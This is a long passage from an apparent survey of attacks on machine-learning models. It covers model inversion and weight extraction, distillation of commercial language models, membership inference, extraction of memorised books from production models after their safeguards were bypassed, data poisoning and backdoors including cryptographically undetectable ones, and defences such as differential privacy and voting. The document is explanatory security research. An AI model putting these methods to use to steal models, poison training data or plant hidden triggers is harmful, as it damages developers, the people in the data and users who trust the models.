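CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. The real photographs in a class have an estimated dimension of about 10, while the images an ordinary network assigns to that class have an estimated dimension of about 3,060. Most of the images it classifies as cats look like noise. For CLIP, which takes larger images with 150,528 dimensions, the images that match a description have an estimated dimension of more than 135,000, and those that match a meaningless string of letters have about the same. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between real photographs and the network's classes exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that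 if the "cat" region nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The manifolds of the most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions. Those for a few classes had about 80 to 140, and some samples from them looked like real horses, dogs or deer.

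A highly robust network whose manifolds nearly fill the space would refute the hypothesis. An easily fooled network whose manifolds were as small as the sets of real photographs would refute the claim that excess dimensions are the main cause of vulnerability. Neither has turned up, but a correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether smaller manifolds make networks robust. Adversarial training may produce robustness and shrink the manifolds as a side effect. A better test would be to shrink the manifolds directly and see whether robust accuracy rises.

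The sampling method also makes the two predictions less independent than they seem. Each sample starts as random noise and stops at the first image the model classifies confidently. If that image is close to the starting point, the sample is still mostly noise, and a collection of such samples will have a high participation ratio for that reason alone.

### How people compare

Human vision is the main evidence that a vision system can be both accurate and robust. In a test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people still did better than the best classifier on attacked images.

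However, adversarial changes can also mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people images altered to fool a group of neural networks. People saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on these images than on copies with the same pattern of changes flipped upside down, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to see. When the picture belonged to neither class, people tended to choose the one the attack targeted. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

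In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people which of two altered copies of an image looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels. Networks and people therefore seem to share some sensitivities, although a change that only slightly shifts people's choices in a forced choice can completely change a network's answer.

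### What "brittle" means

Neural networks, which researchers often call brittle, change their answers quickly when an input is altered in particular directions. An attacker can find these directions, but ordinary images seldom reveal them. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change usually has little effect.

These directions seem to have several causes. Some come from memorised mistakes or overlapping features, and others from faint patterns that help the network classify photographs. Stopping training early was enough to keep Nakkiran's black-and-white classifier robust. Removing a pattern that the network uses to recognise cats will reduce accuracy unless the network learns a better way to recognise them.

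## Stealing models and recovering training data, 2014–2026

Some attackers want to copy a model or recover its training data rather than make it fail. They can often do this from its answers to ordinary queries.

### From a confidence score to a face

In 2014 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that suggested a patient's first dose of the drug warfarin from demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. Their attack, called model inversion, used the dose to infer a genetic marker. The attacker knows the patient's dose and all the other inputs, and tries each possible marker in turn, as Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart explain in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Suppose the model suggests 5 mg for one genetic variant and 3 mg for another. If the patient takes 3 mg, the second variant is more likely, unless it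 is very rare. The attack's guesses were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained on the original data to predict the marker.

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues trained face recognisers on photographs of 40 people, then used the gradient to attack the models, because an attacker cannot try every possible face. Given one person's name, the attacker starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name. This is much like a targeted evasion attack, but with no original image to stay close to.

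The attack took 1.4 seconds against softmax regression, a version of logistic regression for more than two classes. The researchers showed the images to online workers, who had to pick the same person from five photographs or say that the person was not there. The workers were right about 75% of the time, while guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. The attack produced blurrier faces from two neural networks with hidden layers. *The Secret Revealer* describes the early attempts on neural networks as unconvincing and presents an attack that inverts deep networks with high success rates.

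The attack recovers a typical image of a class. It reveals a face here only because each class was one person, whereas an attack on the class "cat" would produce an image of a generic cat.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and watching the confidence score. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the recovered face was unrecognisable. But they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding, which only masks the gradient, as many failed defences against adversarial examples did.

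It is debatable whether the warfarin attack breached the privacy of the people in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that a link between genes and an outward trait holds for everyone, including people who contributed no data. No useful model can avoid revealing such links.

Another of Fredrikson and colleagues' experiments did show that being in the training data increased the privacy risk. They attacked a decision tree trained on 332 people's answers to a survey about steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker had the tree and the number of respondents on each branch. The attack identified only 21% of the respondents who had answered yes, but it produced no false positives. It was much less precise for people outside the training data.

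### Solving for a model's weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can often calculate a simple model's weights exactly. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability p, and anyone who sees p can reverse that step:

w · x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here x is the input the attacker chose, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each query gives one linear equation. A model with n weights has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided no equation can be derived from the others.

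The toy spam filter has five weights and a threshold of 1, which makes b equal to −1. Six queries recover all of it.

| Message | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| free | 0.731 | 1.0 | weight 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| prize | 0.622 | 0.5 | weight 1.5 |
| meeting | 0.100 | −2.2 | weight −1.2 |
| report | 0.130 | −1.9 | weight −0.9 |
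| thanks | 0.142 | −1.8 | weight −0.8 |

Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regressions trained on several public datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and at most 113. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the size of the training set, so an attacker can cheaply copy a model that was expensive to train.

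The equations for a neural network cannot be solved directly in the same way, but an attacker can train a copy on the network's answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The researchers also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, though they had trained those models in their own accounts.

Hiding the confidence scores slows extraction but does not prevent it. Using only the predicted classes, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

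A stolen copy also makes other attacks easier. The attacker can use it as the substitute model for an evasion attack or invert it offline. Recovering all 40 faces directly from the online face recogniser would have taken about 800,000 queries, but copying the model first reduced that to 41,216.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Language models are far too large for this method, but in 2024 *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights to give a score for every token in the vocabulary.

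An attacker can find h, the model's hidden dimension, because the vocabulary is much larger than h. Suppose h is 2 and there are five tokens. Every set of five scores is then a mixture of the same two patterns, so a third set can usually be worked out from two earlier ones. The attacker collects sets of scores until any new set can be worked out from the earlier ones, and the number of independent sets is h. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model used as a test, the count stopped at 2,048, the correct value.

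The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of the h numbers. The commercial services did not return all the scores, but some let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, which gave attackers enough information to reconstruct the rest.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the hidden dimension, h, of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the result, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The last layer is only a small part of a language model and can't serve as a copy of it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer deeper and finds that the scores can also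 reveal a bottleneck there.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without knowing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

The current dispute is about distilling someone else's model. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation against six companies, including those three and Alibaba. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was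 probably aware of it. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures count exchanges without showing how much of those companies' progress came from Claude. Both Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the false accounts and the breach of terms of service.

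In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. These defences may not stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers harder to prevent than direct collection.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means determining whether a model's training data included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

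Models often give more confident answers on records they trained on, especially if they have overfitted, meaning that they fit their training data much better than new data. Shokri and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the difference:

1. Collect or generate records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow models" that imitate the target, keeping track of which records went into each.
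3. Give each shadow model records it trained on and records it did not, and label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier on those labelled outputs, then apply it to the target's output for the record in question.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" (2017) tested whether an attacker could tell if a given record was in a model's training data. On models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, where guessing would score 50%. The attack relied on shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target, and it still reached 90% against Google when these were trained only on synthetic records. Accuracy was over 70% on a model trained on Texas hospital records.

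Membership inference is much weaker on language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known versions of the attack on models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, meaning it ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training set less than 70% of the time.

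For models trained on the web, the right answer is also unclear. A model may know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the book, and near-copies of the same text appear all over the web. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position* as part of a wider argument that such problems have become harder to define.

Testing an attack also requires texts that were definitely not in the training data but resemble those that were. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have gathered such texts after the model was trained. If these texts are newer than the training data, an attack may score well just by recognising recent topics. Retraining the model without the text and comparing the two versions would be the cleanest test, but it is too expensive for a large language model.

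### Training text that models repeat

Recovering a long passage word for word is more convincing evidence that a model trained on it. Carlini and another group did this with GPT-2 in 2021. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they extracted hundreds of training passages, some containing rare and sensitive information, and that later work found more text could be extracted from larger models and from passages repeated more often in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

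Such estimates depend on what counts as memorised, because a model can also complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving OLMo 2, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

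Cooper and colleagues also compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1 70B was trained. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any original passage in the newer book. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 queries. The least likely of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

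Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
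| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

These results come from single runs with different settings, so they cannot be used to rank the models by risk. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The difference between memorised and extractable text may matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court, in a ruling under appeal, found that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. The judges in two American cases remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

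Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that people who are not trying to extract training text see much less of it than attackers do. When they gave three open models everyday sentences, the longest match with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. When they attacked the models by prompting them with the openings of training documents, it averaged 25 to 32. With no prompt at all, the models usually repeated about as much as under attack, but most of that was software licences, code and templates that appear many times on the web.

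### Differential privacy

Rounding scores and blocking suspicious accounts may stop known attacks. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attack can learn about one record. It requires that adding or removing a record barely changes the probability of any result of training:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

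Here D and D′ are any two training sets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible models. This ε measures privacy loss, not the perturbation budget. In practice, developers usually also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data. After seeing the model, the attacker can assign a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) to the record being in the data. This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8, so a guarantee with a large ε may provide little protection. The limit holds even if the attacker has all the weights and unlimited computing power.

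To achieve this, the usual training method caps how far each example can move the weights in one step, then adds random noise. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 10. A pattern shared by 1,000 examples in the batch still stands out, but one found in only three is lost. This makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare cases, unless the developer has much more data. In the 2014 warfarin study, settings strict enough to stop model inversion would have exposed patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

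Differential privacy does not prevent someone from copying a model, and it does not hide facts about a whole population, such as the link between a gene and a drug dose. It also protects repeated text less well. If a passage appears in ten training records, removing all ten can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e^(10ε). With an ε of 1, that is about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a single record. Developers who want to protect text collected from the web therefore also need to find and remove duplicates.

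## Backdoors and poisoned datasets for neural networks, 2016–2023

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where Peter Lee, head of its research division, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

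There is little evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned, though people often cite it as an example. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated their phrases and learned them. Only the learning would count as poisoning. If Tay merely repeated the phrases, users were misusing a feature without changing its training data. Microsoft's Peter Lee did not say how the attack worked.

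Everyone could see Tay's failure within hours. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

### A yellow note on a stop sign

Training a large neural network is expensive, so many users pay another company to train one or download one that is already trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered what a dishonest supplier could do. The user will test the network on images the supplier has never seen and reject it if it is inaccurate. The supplier therefore needs a network that classifies ordinary images well and fails only on images containing a trigger, a pattern the supplier has chosen.

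The supplier copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, mislabels them and trains the network on all the images together. In a test with handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images, and each digit with the trigger was labeled as the next digit up. The network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained one. It gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

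Gu and colleagues then put a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network's average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed limit with 95% confidence. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any sticker, whereas Eykholt's group had to calculate the pattern on theirs because they were attacking a network without a backdoor.

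The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs.

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a network with a backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
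| From a network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived because the neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers the user kept. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. They strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20, but this also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary signs.

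Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because none of the test images contains the trigger. A backdoor also need not lower accuracy on those images. The Swedish network with the first backdoor was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on ordinary signs than the one without a backdoor. A suspicious user could try to guess the trigger, but even a single 5-by-5 patch has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible black-and-white patterns.

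### Poisons with correct labels

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can poison a training set without using wrong labels. A supplier can label images however it likes, but someone who posts pictures online for a dataset collector to find usually can't choose how they are labelled. Wrong labels can also expose an attack, since a person checking the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

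Their attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular picture *t*, say a photograph of a fish. The attacker takes a picture *b* of a dog and alters it by solving

minimise over x: ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The first term makes the altered dog resemble the fish in that layer, and the second keeps it looking like the original dog to a person. The constant β balances the two. Anyone who labels the altered picture will correctly call it a dog. During training, the network has to move its decision boundary to put this odd dog on the dog side, and the fish next to it may end up on that side too.

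Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception-v3, retraining only the final layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned picture. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target, and it always worked. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Defences like RONI, which reject training examples that lower accuracy, would therefore miss the poisoned picture.

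This was an easy case for the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every one, including the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned picture was not enough. The early layers changed so that the poisoned picture looked like an ordinary member of its class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. With about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, the attack worked up to 60% of the time.

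The attacker in these tests also knew the network's weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poisons that work on networks the attacker has never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful attack of this kind on networks trained from scratch. The attack approximately solves the bilevel problem that Biggio's group had set out for support vector machines.

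### Adversarial examples as training data

Shafahi and colleagues' formula closely resembles the one Szegedy's group used to make a network misclassify photographs as ostriches. Before retraining, the network would classify the altered photo of a dog as a fish. The poison is therefore an adversarial example, but the attacker adds it to the training set, correctly labeled as a dog, instead of giving it to the trained network.

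Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples would work as poison. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then used PGD to alter every training image so that this network misclassified it, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. They kept the original labels and trained new networks on the altered images. Because the first network stays fixed, the attacker does not have to retrain it while designing the poison.

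| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% |
| Random noise added | 90.52% |
| Best earlier poisoning method | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples, correct labels | 6.25% |
| Adversarial examples, labelled as the first network saw them | 75.69% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Fowl and colleagues explain the result using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A new network trained on dog images with hidden cat patterns learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", and later classifies real cats as dogs. The result in the last row, obtained with Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling method, supports this explanation.

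The attack needs control of nearly all the data. When a tenth of the training images were clean, a network trained on the mixture scored 85.3%, slightly more than the 82.3% for one trained on the clean tenth alone, so the poisoned images added little. The attack is therefore much more useful to a social media company that wants to display users' photographs without letting others train on them than to an outsider who can add only a few images.

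Adversarial training brought accuracy back up to 83.0%. It teaches a network to ignore changes within the perturbation budget, and each altered image is within that budget of its original, so the network treats the two alike. Differentially private training reached only 24.6%, which is unsurprising because it works by limiting the influence of each example, and here every example was poisoned.

### Buying a share of a dataset

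These experiments all assumed that the attacker could get poisoned pictures into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do that and what it would cost.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures from the same addresses but cannot change the captions. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

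An attack can succeed when only a tiny fraction of the training data is poisoned. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, of their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. They chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen picture to the class they wanted. In a second test, they made a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

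To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements in place of the pictures.

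An attacker poisoning Wikipedia has to time the edits, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, so a malicious edit made just before an article is copied can stay in the training data even after volunteers remove it from the site. The English snapshots started on fixed dates and copied the articles in order at a steady pace, which let the researchers predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. From these predictions and records of how long past vandalism had lasted, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of articles in the English snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on editing and its bans on abusive users would make shares this large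 unlikely in practice.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now include a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets a downloader reject any image that has changed. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular downloading tool. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Checking hashes stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A hash check would discard the other 1.8 million.

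For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day to include trusted editors' corrections. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy works for general crawls of the web, which have no editors and no trusted original to compare against. Language models train on such crawls, and later attackers planted backdoors in the models through text.

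### Nightshade

Artists have used poisoning to defend their work. Companies that train image generators can ignore a website's request not to collect its pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that slightly alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. The researchers hoped the risk of damage would make companies respect such requests. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in the first five days.

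To poison the word "dog", Nightshade takes a captioned photograph of a dog and has an image generator produce a picture of a cat, for example. It then changes the photograph until its features resemble those of the cat picture, much as Shafahi and colleagues had done, and uses a measure of visible difference to keep the changes small. The aim is to corrupt every picture of a dog produced by a model trained on such photographs. This is feasible because the poison mainly has to outweigh other pictures of dogs, which are a small part of the training data. In one dataset of 600 million pictures, only 0.1% had captions with the word "dog", and more than 92% of nouns appeared in under 0.04% of captions.

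In tests on four image generators, 50 poisoned pictures corrupted a chosen concept 70% to 80% of the time, and about 100 did so reliably. An attack that only gave pictures the wrong captions needed 500 to 1,000. Poisoning a concept such as "dog" also damaged related words such as "puppy" and "husky". When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model with 100 pictures each, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

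These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Three of the four were existing models that the researchers updated with only 100,000 clean pictures, so poisoning 250 concepts made a fifth of the new data poison. They trained the fourth from scratch on a million pictures, and the attack required poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. The original training data for the three existing models contained an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept. If the 2% figure held at that scale, poisoning such a model from the start would take about 20,000 pictures per concept. It is unclear whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model.

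Shan and colleagues tried several defences against Nightshade. Filters for high training loss or for captions that did not match the picture caught 47% of the poison while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures. In an independent test, *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public Nightshade program to make as many poisoned pictures as they needed and trained a detector on them. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the detector reconstructs the added pattern, which is more regular than a natural picture, and subtracts it.

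Shan and colleagues had argued that artists would benefit even if their poisoned pictures were detected, because a company that filters them out no longer trains on them. That argument fails if the company can clean the pictures and train on them. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent. Companies may not need a special tool to clean the pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that a general-purpose image model removed protections from pictures and left them looking better than LightShed did, and that LightShed failed against another protection program, Mist.

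### Looking for traces and outvoting the poison

A network with a backdoor has to detect its trigger, so a defender can look for signs of that detection inside the network. A 2018 method records the activity that each training image causes in a late layer, then finds the direction in which this activity varies most within each class (the first principal component). If 50 of 1,000 pictures labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a yellow sticker, they will probably cluster at one end of that direction. The defender removes the most extreme pictures and retrains the network on the rest.

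A user who has the finished network but not its training data can still search for a backdoor's trigger. For each class, the user follows the gradient to find the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of every kind to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. The search is essentially an evasion attack that the defender runs on their own model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls such methods trigger inversion.

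Both methods work best when the trigger is simple and the poisoned examples have something obvious in common. Shan and colleagues tried to detect Nightshade images by their unusual effect on the gradient during training, but caught fewer than 32% of them while also flagging 10% of clean images.

Voting avoids having to find the poison. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that considers each example by itself, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote. Suppose that eight of ten models classify a picture as a dog and two as a cat. Each poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Two poisoned examples could reduce the lead to six against four, and it would take three to produce a tie. The answer is therefore certain to survive any two poisoned examples, whatever they contain. In general it survives as long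 as the number of poisoned examples is less than

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

This is a certified defence for training data, as randomised smoothing is for inputs, and its guarantee is similarly limited. Even when every model agrees, the guarantee holds only if there are fewer than half as many poisoned examples as models. Guaranteed protection against the 1,000 pictures that Carlini and colleagues used would take more than 2,000 models, each trained on a tiny share of the data. Training on less data reduces accuracy. Fowl and colleagues found that a single network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 was 12 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all of it, and voting would recover only some of that loss.

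### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A sufficiently powerful attacker can plant a backdoor without leaving a usable trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. They proved that the company can do this in two ways, depending on what the bank can inspect.

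The first method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and the least important digits as its signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Someone without the key cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof of this assumes, as nearly all of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. But a bank that examined the model's internals might notice the signature checker.

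The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose hidden layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

for many randomly chosen lists of weights g. Only the output layer learns from data. The company follows the training procedure exactly but picks the "random" weights so that adding a secret key to any input x increases every g · x by about half, apart from whole numbers, which make no difference to a cosine. If the value in the inner brackets was 0.1, the cosine was 0.81. At 0.6 it is −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the decision does too. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. This backdoor is easier to leak than the first, since anyone who sees an application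 before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

These proofs apply only to detectors with realistic amounts of computing time. The second proof is also limited to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, and to a similar design based on a different assumption. Practical networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive such training.

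The attacker must also control the training process or its random numbers, and someone who only posts pictures on the web controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko proved a related limit for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor can run the same training and recover the rule. The proof does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, and it does not cover pictures optimised to act as poison, like those of Shafahi and colleagues.

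The undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can learn about adversarial examples by inspecting a model. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that looked identical to a robust one but had an adversarial example next to every input. A user who distrusts the supplier can still apply randomised smoothing, whose guarantee holds for any network. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend it but warn that it protects only against changes up to a size the user chooses, so a trainer who knows that size can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

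## Adversarial inputs to language models, 2019–2026

Attacks on language models differ from attacks on image classifiers in three ways. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can make a pixel 1% brighter, and can only replace it with a different word. There is also no perturbation budget, or limit on how much the attacker may change the input, because a model that should never explain how to build a bomb should refuse whatever the user writes. Success is also harder to check, because a classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, while a language model writes free text, and "harmful" text has no formal definition.

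### Phrases that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that would make a model fail on almost any text. They called these phrases universal triggers. The phrases exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, unlike backdoors, which an attacker plants in the model.

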